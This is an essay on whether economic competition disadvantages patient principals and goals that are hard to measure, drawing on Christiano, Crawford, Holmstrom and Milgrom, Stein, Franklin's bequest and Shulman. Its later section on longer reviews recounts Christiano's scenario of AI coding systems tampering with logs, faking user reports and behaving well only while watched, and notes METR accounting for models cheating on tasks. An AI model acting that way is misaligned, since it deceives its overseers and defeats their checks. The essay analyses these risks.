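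A principal with its own money still relies on others to respect its ownership. A large fortune that sits untouched for decades attracts governments, relatives and thieves. Hanson suggests that this is why families, nations and religions have invested in children, converts, prestige and war, which are harder for an agent to steal or mismanage than accumulated assets. Patience makes expropriation more likely only by leading people to build up visible wealth. If David inherited Clara's fortune, the government could take it from him as easily as from her.

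The last kind of loss is a change of values, and it does affect patient principals more, since a plan that lasts two centuries must be carried out by many people in succession. Christiano noted that a foundation can expand only by hiring people, and that new staff gradually pull its values back towards those of the population it recruits from. Hanson mentions the saying that families go from rags to riches to rags in three generations.

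*Heterogeneous time preference and the distribution of wealth* (Andolfatto and Redekop, 1998) shows how much this matters. In models like the one with two savers, only the most patient people end up with any wealth. The paper avoids that result by assuming that some people die in each period and leave their wealth to descendants whose discount rates are random and independent of their own. More patient people are still richer on average, but they no longer own everything.

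Over a generation of thirty years, Clara grows about 2.5 times as rich as David, which gives her 71 per cent of their joint wealth. But if her heir is as likely to be impatient like David as patient like her, competition rewards patience within each generation without the gains building up among patient owners. An AI system that kept its principal's values from one generation to the next would remove this obstacle for its owner.

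### Crawford's doubts

Crawford wrote his 2024 paper as a reply to Christiano. Its simplest run leaves out the fanatics and again starts the decent group at 1 per cent of the population. If that group multiplies 10 per cent faster than everybody else per unit of time, which may be a year or a decade, it eventually makes up nearly the whole population. Crawford says that it reaches 5 per cent within 7 units, but his equation gives about 17. His figures for a 50 per cent advantage fit the equation: the group reaches 10 per cent after 5 years and 60 per cent after 10.

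These advantages are far larger than Clara's. Her wealth grows 3 percentage points a year faster than David's, and at that pace a group that starts with a 1 per cent share needs 55 years to reach 5 per cent. Patience therefore gives little advantage in a contest that ends early. If some actor became able to fix the values of the future permanently after ten years, Clara would by then hold only 57 per cent of her joint wealth with David.

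One of Crawford's runs supports Christiano. Ten fanatical groups take turns doubling in size, with the other nine shrinking by 20% each turn, while the decent group grows by 50% every turn. Some fanatical group is always growing faster than the decent group, yet the decent group can end up larger than any of them because its growth is steady. This is encouraging for principals who avoid ruin and keep reinvesting.

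But Crawford doubts that people who care about the long run will gain influence, even in a world without fanatics. He argues that they have stronger reasons than others to avoid radical action, because they take the size of the stakes more seriously, are more aware that their actions could have unexpected consequences, and are less sure that their present values are right. People with short horizons may act boldly and shape the future by accident. His example is Donald Trump, who he thinks is best described as having short horizons. Trump's decision to take the United States out of the Paris climate agreement could have had effects lasting far beyond his presidency.

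The example concerns who affects the future, and people can do that without holding many resources. The decent group hesitates because it is cautious and doubts its own values. A low discount rate alone does not explain the hesitation, since Crawford's fanatics care about the distant future just as much, yet he expects them to be quicker to seize power and to use new technology in radical ways. If his argument is right, a contest that rewards bold, irreversible moves penalises caution and doubt, but patient people without those traits may do very well.

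Crawford doesn't predict that fanatics or people with short horizons will prevail. But the example of the two savers can't rule that out, because it assumes that both earn the same return and that nobody interferes with them.

### Franklin's two hundred years

Benjamin Franklin tried something close to the savers' example. In a codicil to his will, dated 23 June 1789, he left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia. Swett writes in *Guide to the Franklin Fund records* that the Boston money was for loans to "young married artificers" under twenty-five. The town's selectmen were to manage it with the ministers of its oldest Episcopalian, Congregational and Presbyterian churches. Franklin had himself become a printer with the help of a loan, according to Mental Floss. His borrowers would pay 5 per cent a year, and the interest would go back into the fund, according to *Ben Franklin’s Gift That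 Keeps On Giving*.

At 5 per cent, £1,000 grows to about £131,500 in a hundred years. Franklin wanted the cities to spend roughly three quarters of that on public purposes and leave the rest for another century. He expected each bequest to reach £4,061,000 by the end of the second century and chose not to plan any further ahead, according to When and Where in Boston's *Franklin Fund is established*.

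When the second century ended in 1990, Boston's fund held about $4.5 million and Philadelphia's about $2 million (Billy Penn, 2023). Franklin had expected some $16 million for each city, at the exchange rate when he died of about $4 to the pound. Boston reached a little over a quarter of this and Philadelphia about an eighth. If both cities took out three quarters of the money halfway through, as he intended, the final sums imply returns of roughly 4.3 per cent a year in Boston and 3.9 per cent in Philadelphia. Over two centuries, a shortfall of about one percentage point a year was enough to lose most of the money he had hoped for.

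Part of the shortfall came from the plan itself. Franklin's figure assumed that every pound would always be out on loan and that every borrower would repay. Since the loans paid 5 per cent, idle money or bad debts could pull the average return below that rate, but nothing could raise it above. Billy Penn attributes Boston's larger sum to "different management". The two cities received the same amount on the same terms, so the difference between their sums reflects their trustees' actions and luck.

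The Boston trust also survived an attempt to end it early. Grunge's *Here's Who Inherited Benjamin Franklin's Money After He Died* reports that in 1958 the Massachusetts legislature and governor passed a law that would have given the whole fund to the Franklin Institute, but a court intervened. The trustees also changed whom they lent to. Franklin had written of lending to craftsmen who had served an apprenticeship in the town, but from 1960 more than 7,000 medical students received loans over thirty years. In Philadelphia, his instructions divided the final sum between the city and the state of Pennsylvania, which left the city with about $520,000.

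Franklin avoided several of the dangers that patient principals face. His fund had no clients who could withdraw their money, and the trust lasted its full two hundred years. Each city's money grew at least five-hundredfold in dollars, even after the payments at the halfway point. But the American economy grew much more in dollars over the same period, so both funds' share of resources shrank. Franklin was patient enough to keep the money invested that long, but his wish to help young tradesmen limited what it could earn.

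## Whether competition works against goals that are hard to measure

A patient principal can wait for results, but it may still be unable to show others that it is making progress, or even to tell whether it is. In Part I of *What failure looks like*, Christiano explains why machine learning would make hard-to-measure goals fall further behind easily measured ones.

### Why scored goals advance faster

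His example is somebody who wants Bob to vote for Alice. They can try many ways of persuading him and see which ones work, or build a good model of Bob's behaviour and search it for actions that lead him to vote for Alice. Neither method helps if they want Bob to work out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants. They can't observe which of their attempts helped him, so they have to understand the question well enough to know why their advice is good.

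The advantage of goals like winning Bob's vote builds up in steps:

1. Somebody can tell quickly and cheaply how well an attempt went.
2. This makes it worthwhile to try a great many things.
3. People keep the attempts with the highest scores and drop the rest.
4. The surviving attempts become the starting point for the next round, so the gains accumulate.

AI greatly increases the number of attempts. Suppose that the amount of good attempts do is normally distributed. The best of ten attempts will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a thousand about 3.2. A principal whose score tracks the goal perfectly gets the whole improvement. A principal whose score has a correlation of only 0.3 with the goal gains about 0.5 standard deviations by picking the highest scorer of ten attempts, and about 1.0 by picking the highest scorer of a thousand. Both principals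 benefit from the extra attempts, but the gap between their gains roughly doubles.

In this calculation the hard-to-measure goal still improves, but Christiano expects the proxies to eventually stop tracking the goals. Profit is a proxy for how well corporations serve consumers, and he expects corporations to end up raising it mostly by manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft, and police forces to reduce complaints by suppressing them. He expects people to notice such failures for a while and fix the proxies. As the system grows more complex, finding fixes will require trial and error, so the fixes will also be chosen by something easy to measure.

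He adds that some states may "really put on the brakes", but that they will rapidly fall behind economically and militarily. This claim makes the story a competitive-drift argument, but he doesn't say how far behind they would fall.

### When slow progress costs resources

The steps above explain why some principals get more of what they want, but competition acts on resources, and a principal can be bad at reaching its goal without becoming poorer. For example, a foundation with a large endowment that wants its country to be wiser in fifty years can't tell whether the lectures it pays for do any good. But a useless lecture costs the same as a good one, so the foundation's spending, c, is the same either way. Poor measurement reduces the foundation's share only if it lowers the return on what the foundation owns, r, or the inflow from outside allocators, f.

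Measurability affects the rate of return, r, when measurable work earns more. Suppose AI tools raise a shop chain's return from 10 to 20 per cent, because the chain can test prices and shelf layouts against daily sales. The same tools raise a publisher's return only from 10 to 12 per cent, because nobody can tell within a day whether an editor's judgement was sound. If the two start with equal capital and reinvest everything, the chain will hold about two thirds of their combined capital after ten years.

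Competition works against goals that are hard to measure when outside funders pay for measurable results. Suppose two charities each own €1 million and spend a fifth of their resources every year. One vaccinates children and sends its donors an exact count. The other teaches parents to talk more with their children and can send only letters from grateful families. If donors replace everything the vaccination charity spends but only half of what the parenting charity spends, the parenting charity shrinks by 10 per cent a year. After ten years it has about €350,000, roughly a quarter of what the two own together, even though it may have done more good than the vaccination charity in every one of those years.

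A principal that wants to avoid both effects can make money its goal for now, as the woman saving for a hospital does. The foundation could invest its endowment in the same shares as everybody else and spend nothing on lectures for forty years, and its wealth would grow as fast as that of investors who care only about wealth. The parenting charity can't do this, because the children it wants to help will have grown up by then.

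If the foundation saves first, it still won't know which lectures work when it finally spends the money, and other principals will have had forty years to get better at persuading voters of things that aren't true. Making the country wiser may cost far more by then. Money is also a less reliable measure of control over resources than it seems. Christiano contrasts the easy goal of "increasing my wealth on paper" with the hard goal of increasing "my effective control over resources". He imagines investors who own shares in ever more profitable companies and try to use the profits to affect the world, surrounded by advisers who manipulate them into believing that they have succeeded. On paper their share of resources would not fall, but other people would be deciding what the money was for.

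### Firms that chase metrics and firms that face reality

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, criticised Part I in an essay and then debated it with Christiano in online comments. He had read it as arguing that companies, to survive, would have to adopt narrow AI systems trained on simple metrics. He doubted that the pressure would be so strong, because the biggest technology companies have very large cash reserves and most public institutions are almost immune to pressure to improve their results. He also thought that the economy runs mainly on innovation, which is hard to measure.

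Christiano replied that easily measured goals are already easier to pursue, so organisations that pursue them tend to succeed and outcompete the others. He expected AI to increase this difference, but he wasn't predicting fiercer competition. Ngo later added a note that he no longer fully endorsed that part of his essay.

But he still thought that metric-chasing organisations win only where their success is determined by people who look at easily measured metrics, "and not by reality". He gave examples of firms whose success does depend on reality. A firm that wants its employees to hold beliefs that are correct in easily checked ways will lose to one whose employees think usefully. One that maximises revenue growth is more likely to go bankrupt than one that aims for sustainable growth, and chasing short-term customer retention loses customers in the long run. He thought the worrying case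 was an organisation that depends on politicians who look only at metrics. Even there he found the pressure weak, since politicians ignore most of what economists tell them about raising GDP.

Christiano answered that earning more money, gaining users and surviving over the long term are also easily measured goals. Firms benefit because these goals are closely connected to quicker measures of the same things. He thought charities with a bottom-line metric also seem better at reaching the goals it captures, such as winning donors. In his account, the advantage is mainly internal, because a measurable goal makes an organisation more coherent and stable.

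Much of this disagreement disappears once r and f are separated. Ngo's failing firms chose a bad proxy for long-run profit and would have done better with a good one. Bankruptcy is itself a measure that is easy to observe. Market competition therefore penalizes firms that measure profit badly, but it does not protect goals that profit leaves out. Ngo is right, though, that firms are rewarded for making money, however they make it. A publisher that values readers' trust for its own sake may earn more than a rival that measures success by clicks, if trust is what sells books.

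His case is strongest where the person who set the goal also experiences the result. George Dantzig, who invented a method for solving optimisation problems with many constraints, once used a computer to plan his diet. The first plan included 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next plan included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After a few more attempts he gave up and ate sensibly. The faulty proxy did no harm because Dantzig could see for himself that the plans were bad. A donor who pays for parenting lessons in another city would find it much harder to judge the results.

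Christiano thinks "generalizations of short-term metrics" make large groups of people more effective, perhaps also because of coherence. A shopkeeper who wants to improve her street can rely on her own judgement, but a thousand employees who share that aim will disagree about which projects serve it, and no result will settle the argument. Managers may spend their time on internal politics, or each department may follow its own idea of a good street. A rival whose staff all try to raise sales can settle such arguments by checking which projects raise sales. If Christiano is right, hard-to-measure goals are a handicap mainly for large organisations, which hold most resources.

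He didn't support the claim with data, and some organisations seem to be evidence against it. Churches and universities have lasted for centuries with goals that are hard to measure. Many of them hold together through shared training and belief, and recruit people who already share their goals. Their survival alone doesn't show whether they would grow as fast as a sales-driven firm of the same size.

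### Paying for work that nobody can score

Economists have studied how much a poor measure costs an employer. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, model an employer who can't observe effort and pays partly by a noisy score. For a single task the reasoning goes as follows:

1. The worker chooses an amount of effort, t, which is worth t to the employer. It costs her C(t), and each further unit costs more than the last. The employer sees only a score, equal to t plus random noise with variance V.
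2. The wage is a fixed sum plus a fraction b of the score. She adds effort until the last unit costs her as much as it earns, so C′(t) = b.
3. The noise makes her pay vary even when her effort does not. If her aversion to risk is a, she needs an extra ½ab²V to accept this.
4. Let k be the curvature of her costs, C″, which tells how quickly extra effort becomes harder. A slightly higher b yields extra effort worth (1 − b)/k after her own costs, and adds abV to the cost of risk. The best contract sets these equal, which gives b = 1/(1 + a × k × V).

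When a × k is 1, b is 0.8 with a fairly accurate score (V = 0.25) and 0.2 with a poor one (V = 4). If k is the same for both workers, the one with the poor score puts in a quarter as much effort, even though both contracts are the best available. A principal whose only task is hard to measure therefore gets less work for its money. If it sells that work for a living, its r is lower, and if it lives on an endowment, it reaches less of its goal with the same wealth.

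The paper is mainly about jobs with several parts. Its example is the proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking, and speaking and writing well, which the tests didn't cover. In 1989 a school in Greenville, South Carolina caught a geography teacher who had passed her pupils the answers to statewide tests to improve her own rating.

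Suppose a teacher on a fixed salary spends 20 hours a week on basic skills and 20 on everything else. A bonus for test scores leads her to work 45 hours, 40 of them on the basic skills that are tested. If pupils need both kinds of teaching, one could value her week by multiplying the two numbers of hours and taking the square root. The value falls from 20 to about 14, although she works harder and her measured results improve. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the best contract in such cases can be a fixed wage, even when part of the job can be measured well. In general, the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the incentives should be for every other task that competes for the same person's attention.

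A hard-to-measure goal can make a firm worse at meeting its measurable ones. A publisher that wants both sales and trust should limit sales bonuses, because strong ones would pull its editors away from the work that earns trust. A rival that wants only sales can pay commission and will sell more in the short run.

But the publisher can reduce the damage by organising the work differently. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer with two workers should give one the tasks that are easiest to measure and the other the rest, even if the workers are equally able. The first worker then gets strong incentives and the second weaker ones. An employer can also use rules instead of bonuses, such as limits on what staff do on the side. They think this fits several patterns in business. Franchise owners have strong performance incentives, whereas managers of identical company-owned shops receive no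 incentive pay. A newspaper may pay a freelancer by the word but give its staff reporters a salary.

The separation works for principals too. The foundation can hire an ordinary fund manager, reward him for returns, and keep him away from decisions about lectures. Ben could run his bakery with the same sales bonuses as Anna and leave the festival to people on fixed pay. In both cases r doesn't fall, and the difficulty of measuring the goal affects only how well the money is spent. The publisher can't do this so easily, because the same editing produces both its sales and its reputation. Goals that are part of how the principal earns its living are the most exposed to loss through r.

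### Measurement problems that look like impatience

Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, showed that company managers can act as if only the next quarter mattered even when everybody is patient and investors make no mistakes. Critics of the stock market often accuse managers of this behaviour, but even if they are right, it does not follow that managers or the market have high discount rates.

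In his model, a manager can raise this year's earnings by giving up a larger amount next year. She may spend less on looking after clients, or raise prices and lose customers who would have stayed for years. Investors use earnings to estimate what the company is worth, but they can't see how she raised them, because such investments are mixed in with ordinary running costs.

Let ρ be the true yearly discount rate, π the fraction of her shares that she sells each year, and α the weight that investors give to the latest earnings when they predict future ones. An extra euro of reported earnings then raises the value of the company by α/ρ euros. She goes on sacrificing the future until the last euro of extra earnings now costs

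(1 + ρ)/(1 − π) × (1 + πα/ρ)

euros next year. Suppose that ρ is 10 per cent, that she sells a tenth of her shares each year, and that α is 0.2. Each extra euro of earnings adds €2 to the company's value, and the formula gives €1.47. She will turn down any unseen investment that returns less than 47 per cent. An observer who watched her choices would conclude that she discounts the future at 47 per cent a year, but her actual rate is 10 per cent, the same as everybody else's. If she never had to sell, she would accept every project that returned more than 10 per cent.

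Investors know how much managers pad their earnings and subtract it, so they aren't deceived. Stein compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, because if one manager stopped padding, investors would still subtract the usual amount and undervalue her company. Everybody would be better off if nobody padded, but if investors expected honest figures, each manager would have a reason to inflate hers.

*Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons* explains why investors who hold shares only briefly needn't cause short-term behaviour on their own. When a company modernises its plant, the share price rises as soon as other investors understand the new plant's value, so even traders with the shortest holding periods can gain without waiting for it to pay off. But somebody has to be able to recognise a good investment when the company makes it. In Stein's model, investors can't, and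 a longer holding period helps only because a holder who doesn't sell needn't care whether others can see the investment's value.

Other metrics can have a similar effect. Aghion and Stein (2008) treat a firm's choice between fast growth and high profit margins as a multitask problem of the kind Holmstrom and Milgrom described, and study how it interacts with the way the stock market evaluates firms. If investors look mainly at growth, a manager worried about the share price may spend heavily to raise later sales. She would seem patient, but she would be responding to the same pressure as a manager who cuts costs.

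The evidence on short-term behaviour by companies is hard to interpret for the same reason. The economist Michael Jensen argued that the stock market can't be short-sighted, because share prices rise when companies announce new investments. Stein agrees that the market is rational, but says this doesn't show whether managers are short-sighted. If they approve only projects that return 47 per cent, share prices will rise when they announce one. Jensen also pointed to young companies such as Genentech, which had high share prices while they were losing money. This fits the model, because the current earnings of a company without a finished product reveal little about its future. α is therefore close to zero, and the manager has little reason to inflate earnings.

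In 2013, McKinsey and the Canada Pension Plan Investment Board surveyed more than 1,000 directors and senior executives. Forty-four per cent said they set strategy with a horizon of less than three years, and 73 per cent said the horizon should be longer than three years. If they meant it, many of them were using a shorter horizon than they thought best. But executives have an interest in calling for longer horizons, since a chief executive is hard to dismiss if nobody can judge the results for ten years.

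In Stein's model, a family that owns its whole company and never sells makes every investment that returns more than 10 per cent, so over time it should grow faster than a listed rival that skips most of them. If growth alone decides the contest, competition therefore works against the firm that outside investors scrutinize. The listed company has the advantage if the industry needs more capital than a family has, because it can raise money and the family can't. Shleifer and Vishny's fund managers also relied on outside money, and their clients withdrew it at the worst moment.

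### Firms that had to report more often

An ideal test to separate impatience from poor measurement would change how often outsiders score a firm but keep its owners and managers the same. Changes in reporting rules come fairly close. The US Securities and Exchange Commission began to require half-yearly reports in 1955 and quarterly ones in 1970, and many firms had already increased the frequency voluntarily. In *Frequent Financial Reporting and Managerial Myopia*, Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam (2018) compared firms that began to report more often between 1950 and 1970 with similar firms that did not. They found that the firms that reported more often later invested less, by an economically large amount, and concluded that frequent reports made managers more short-sighted.

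This design does not change the discount rate of the people in charge. If their impatience had caused low investment, investment would have been low under annual reports too. The comparison is less reliable for firms that changed voluntarily, since a firm may start publishing quarterly figures in response to a change in its situation, such as a need to attract new shareholders.

Britain required listed companies to publish quarterly statements from 2007 and dropped the rule in 2014. *Consequences of Mandatory Quarterly Reporting* (Nallareddy, Pozen and Rajgopal, 2017) found that introducing the rule had no significant effect on how much companies invested, but led more managers to publish earnings forecasts and more analysts to follow the companies. By the end of 2015 fewer than 10 per cent of companies had stopped quarterly reporting, and those that stopped didn't invest significantly more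 than those that continued.

The two results needn't contradict each other. The British rule let companies describe their quarter in words, without full accounts, so it gave outsiders a less exact measure of performance than an American quarterly report did. And since so few companies stopped issuing the statements when they could, investors probably wanted them whatever the law required. Together, the studies suggest that more frequent reporting can reduce long-term investment, and that the size of the effect depends on what the reports contain and how much the company depends on the people who read them. They don't support a general claim that quarterly figures make firms short-sighted.

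### More code without more users

Software is a good place to look for the effect Christiano predicts, because computers can score much of the work automatically. In a study described in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI tools raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent. Releases of finished software rose by only 30 per cent, and downloads didn't show a corresponding rise.

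All of these quantities are easy to count, but some are closer than others to what a software company wants. Activity is the closest to the programmer's daily work and improved the most. But a customer gets nothing from it until there is a release, and the company gets little from a release that nobody downloads. Downloads may lag behind, or they may be limited by how many people want new software. Either way, a company whose investors reward it for activity would gain through f, while one that depends on sales would so far have gained much less through r. This fits Ngo's view that a metric can make an organisation grow only if the organisation pleases somebody who looks at the metric.

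Even an automatic score can become doubtful when the system being tested learns to satisfy it in unintended ways. METR, a research organisation, estimates the *time horizon* of AI models, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that a model completes half the time. In June 2026 it estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol using three ways of counting cheating, and it doesn't regard the figures as robust. A model that finds a way round the task passes the test, but with a result nobody would want. Somebody then has to judge how much that run should count, and an automatic score was supposed to make such judgements unnecessary.

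### Judging over longer periods

An obvious remedy for unreliable short-term scores is to judge people less often and over a longer period. The game theory paper *Performance Feedback in Long-Run Relationships* discusses *review strategies*, in which an evaluator collects signals about somebody for many periods, gives no feedback in the meantime, and imposes a penalty at the end if too few of the signals were good. According to the paper, the number of periods pooled in an efficient review is of the order of 1/(1 − δ), where δ is the weight that players give to the next period relative to the present one. That is about ten periods if δ is 0.9, and about a hundred if the players are more patient and δ is 0.99.

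Longer reviews help because luck averages out. Suppose a diligent worker produces a good signal 60 per cent of the time and a lazy one 50 per cent. After 25 periods the expected difference is 2.5 good signals, about one standard deviation of luck, so the evaluator will often confuse them. After 400 periods the expected difference is 40 signals, while one standard deviation is only about 10. Averaging also changes the incentives in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. If the worker with the poor score keeps up the same effort for sixteen periods and her employer pays her by the average, the variance falls from 4 to a quarter and the best b rises from 0.2 to 0.8.

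Which goals survive therefore depends partly on how patient outside allocators are. A donor who reviews the parenting charity every ten years can see differences that one year's figures would hide, and can base funding on them. The charity's own patience has no effect on what the donor can see. But averaging helps only if the score is right on average. If a test leaves out curiosity every year, more years of results will make the school board's measure more precise without making it include curiosity.

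Longer reviews also change what people learn to hide, and Christiano has described how this might happen with AI. A company trains an AI system to write software and rewards it for what users and monitoring tools report in the first hour after release. This favours good code, but also tampering with the logs, faking user reports or otherwise covering up trouble. Weeks later the company discovers some of the tampering, perhaps because visitors aren't coming back, and trains the system not to behave that way.

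The system may learn not to tamper at all, or only not to tamper in ways the company would later catch. If 95 per cent of systems care only about the first hour and 5 per cent have longer-term goals, the short-sighted ones will take every quick opportunity to cheat, and the company will weed them out. The remaining 5 per cent will behave well for as long as anyone is looking. Christiano "wildly" guessed a 40 per cent chance that such tampering would become a significant problem if developers kept using roughly the same techniques.

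Another participant in the discussion doubted that companies would let tampering get that far. He compared such a system to a dishonest employee or careless accountants, which companies take costly steps to avoid because they bear much of the loss themselves. Christiano agreed that tampering would probably hurt profits. But he thought that the quick fix of training away every instance found would usually restore them, so companies would have no urgent reason to look for a better solution.

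The systems in Christiano's story are disobedient, but the same selection works on people too. A city that finds its schools coaching pupils for the yearly test may decide to judge them by their former pupils' earnings at thirty. Schools that focused only on the next test will lose their funding. Good schools will do well, but so will some that have learned to admit children who would have earned a lot anyway. The new rule stops penalizing schools for planning for the long term. It may make no difference to a school that wants its pupils to become good parents, because earnings don't measure that either.

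One of the main differences between Ngo and Christiano was how far they thought a longer review could substitute for the goal itself. Ngo distinguished the feedback developers use to train an AI system from the checks society can make after its release, which take far more resources. He expected whole academic disciplines to study the effects of the most powerful systems. He thought a system that passed those checks without having trained on them would most likely be following its instructions, since very few other motives would lead it to do well on both the training feedback and the later checks.

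Christiano expected the gap between the two kinds of feedback to be smaller. He thought it realistic, for example, to train on ten thousand past examples of plans that took a year. He asked Ngo to imagine that developers train systems on people's verdicts after a week and decide whether to release them based on verdicts after a year, though everybody cares about the verdict after a hundred years. He called that much better than the actual situation, and still saw a significant probability that the systems would work over one year but not indefinitely.

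## Whether competition works against goals that use up resources

Suppose a school could measure exactly how good its pupils became as parents, and its founder cared about every future year equally. The founder might still lose ground to others, because the teaching uses up money that doesn't come back. This spending raises c. But competition affects goals that use up resources every year very differently from goals that use them up only once, on a date their holders can choose.

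### Four kinds of goal

Goals can be sorted by when they need resources and whether the resources return:

- For Anna, who wants the largest business she can build, growth is the goal itself. The same is true of the values that Carlsmith calls locust-like.
- For the family publisher, growth is a by-product. It wants its readers' trust, and trust sells books.
- The woman saving for a hospital has a deferrable goal, which needs resources only at the end.
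- Ben and the language trust have goals that need spending now.

Anna's c is zero, and so is the hospital saver's until 2060. The publisher's devotion to its readers may even raise its r. Only Ben and the language trust spend without return during the contest. A locust that burns fuel to reach new land sooner is investing, because the fuel helps it grow.

Whether a goal can wait depends partly on prices. If savings earn 5 per cent a year and the cost of building hospitals rises by 3 per cent, the savings can pay for about 2 per cent more hospital with each year of waiting. If land prices rise by 7 per cent a year, a forest foundation earning the same return can buy about 2 per cent less forest with each year it waits. The language trust cannot make up for waiting with any amount of money once the last fluent speaker has died.

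It also matters whether the cost grows with the principal's wealth. Ben spends half his profit, so he pays for a bigger festival as he gets richer, and his share of the joint capital shrinks towards zero. If he spent €5,000 every summer, the cost of the first festival, he would have €386,000 after twenty years instead of €265,000. His share would fall from 50 per cent to 36 per cent over those twenty years and eventually settle at a third. If AI systems doubled both owners' returns, it would settle at 43 per cent.

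A fixed cost therefore reduces a principal's share by a limited amount, and by less when returns are high. This matters for one of the most important humane goals, keeping a given number of people alive and comfortable, because the cost needn't rise as fast as the wealth of whoever pays for it.

### Patience without accumulation

Clara's wealth grew at r − ρ because she had logarithmic utility. Economists often use a more general form, *constant relative risk aversion*, in which spending C in a year gives utility C^(1−θ)/(1−θ). The number θ (theta) describes how quickly extra spending loses its value. If she spends half as much, an extra euro becomes 2^θ times as valuable to her, which is twice as valuable at θ = 1 (the logarithmic case) and 1,024 times as valuable at θ = 10. Where there is no risk, θ measures how much she dislikes uneven spending, and it equals one divided by the intertemporal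 elasticity of substitution.

The derivation changes only slightly:

1. An extra euro of spending at time t is worth e^(−ρt) × C(t)^(−θ) to her.
2. On the best plan she cannot gain by moving a euro between now and time t, so e^(rt) × e^(−ρt) × C(t)^(−θ) = C(0)^(−θ).
3. Her spending therefore grows at the rate (r − ρ)/θ. She always spends the same fraction of her wealth, r − (r − ρ)/θ, so her wealth grows at that rate too.

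Suppose the return is 5 per cent a year. Emma pays for a free clinic and cares about patients in a hundred years as much as about patients today, so her ρ is zero. But she can't bear to let the clinic go short in any year, so her θ is 10. Felix discounts the future at 2 per cent a year and has a θ of 1. Emma's wealth grows by 0.5 per cent a year and Felix's by 3 per cent. If both start with €100,000, after sixty years she has about €135,000 and he has about €605,000, so Felix holds 82 per cent of their joint wealth even though he is less patient.

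Emma starts by spending €4,500 a year and Felix €2,000, and he doesn't overtake her for about 32 years. If the clinic's early patients matter as much as the later ones, as she believes, her plan is the best one for her goals. She would need a θ below about 1.7 to grow as fast as Felix.

In the limiting case, a foundation with a ρ of zero and an extremely high θ spends all its income every year and never touches its capital. Many endowments follow roughly this rule, and people usually admire it as a way of looking after future generations. But the foundation's wealth never grows, so in an economy that grows by 3 per cent a year, its share of resources halves every 23 years.

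A higher return widens the gap between Emma's and Felix's growth rates, although it left the gap between Clara's and David's unchanged. If the return doubled to 10 per cent, Emma's growth rate would rise to only 1 per cent, while Felix's would rise to 8. A higher return favours principals who can shift their spending to later years, and whether they can do so depends on their goals, not on how much they care about the future.

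### Saving first and spending later

Principals who can wait to use resources for their goals may give up very little. *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading* (2012), a blog post by Carl Shulman, considers an extreme case in which two civilisations begin to settle an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to use star systems to support many people living rich, happy lives. The Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. Shulman argues that the Eudaimonians can expand almost exactly as fast if they spend nothing on happiness until they have reached the most distant accessible galaxies.

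His estimate of the cost runs as follows:

1. The fastest way to settle space is probably with robotic probes that build copies of themselves at each star they reach.
2. Such a probe has to carry an enormous store of information for navigation and manufacturing. An instruction to create happy lives later might add a billionth to it.
3. The rest of the probe, such as its engines and factories, may weigh orders of magnitude more than its data, so the instruction might slow the probe by only a trillionth.
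4. While the Locusts travel 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians fall behind by a hundredth of a light-year. Meteorites and the uneven distances between stars would make far more difference than that.

The outcome depends heavily on the size of the handicap. Suppose the two civilisations start 10 light-years apart in a space that doesn't expand, and whoever first reaches a star keeps it. If the Eudaimonians always travel 1 per cent more slowly, they get a ball of stars about 500 light-years in radius, a small part of one galaxy, and the Locusts get everything else. If the Eudaimonians are slower by a trillionth, their ball has a radius of about 5 trillion light-years. Shulman points out that the expansion of the universe puts all but the nearest few billion light-years out of reach, so the contest would end long before so small a handicap mattered. Without that limit, even a trillionth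 would eventually leave the Eudaimonians with a tiny share of the stars.

The economist Robin Hanson, commenting on the post, agreed with the reasoning but added that the plan takes "a lot of foresight and self-control". Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a person who has it. Another reader suggested that settlers might have to put all their resources into attack and defence to survive, leaving nothing for happiness. Shulman thought that interstellar distances would give them some protection. He conceded that defence might interfere with very slow plans, such as drawing energy from a star system over trillions of years, but thought that settlers could at least use the resources quickly.

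The woman saving for a hospital is in the same position as the Eudaimonians, on a smaller scale, as long as nobody takes her savings and she still wants a hospital in 2060. Ben is not in that position, because his festival can't wait.

### When copying fails

Carlsmith gives other reasons why a principal might be unable or unwilling to copy a rival that is otherwise no stronger. The principal may refuse to lie, cheat or steal when the rival is prepared to. The winning strategy may also cause what the principal wants to prevent. For example, someone who wants less suffering can't get rich by exploiting people, as a rival might, and repair the damage afterwards, because those people will already have suffered. Both reasons lower r, though a scrupulous principal may recover some of the loss through f if customers and allies prefer to deal with honest people.

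Good values may also require protecting frail human beings. A rival without people to protect has nobody to feed and fewer weak points. Feeding people takes a limited amount of resources, like Ben's fixed festival. Their vulnerability may be a bigger disadvantage, because an enemy who can threaten a population can demand concessions worth much more than its upkeep.

Some agents may not mind *value drift*, a gradual change in what they or their successors want, so they can save the resources that others use to prevent it. Others may gain ground by using methods that cause suffering, which they would regret if they stopped to think. This is close to Crawford's doubt about whether cautious people will win influence.

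The same goes for politics. Carlsmith notes that the good record of liberal societies covers only about a hundred years, which he thinks is thin evidence about which of all possible political arrangements is the most competitive. A much less pleasant arrangement may grow faster.

He also admits that his argument is unfair in one way: he can pick the rival from among all possible value systems, and it would be surprising if none of them had an advantage over good values. A rival with bad goals may also have scruples or people to protect. So showing that some possible rival has an advantage doesn't show that any actual competitor does. For principals who already exist, one has to compare their particular goals, as with Emma and Felix.

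### Races everyone would stop, and rivals who would not

In his July 2025 talk, Carlsmith distinguishes two problems that he thinks people too often conflate. In a negative-sum dynamic, competition leaves every participant worse off than they would be under some available alternative. For example, two states that fear each other build large arsenals, although both would rather have smaller ones and spend the savings elsewhere. In a failure of the strategy-stealing assumption, competition puts good values at a disadvantage even without such waste.

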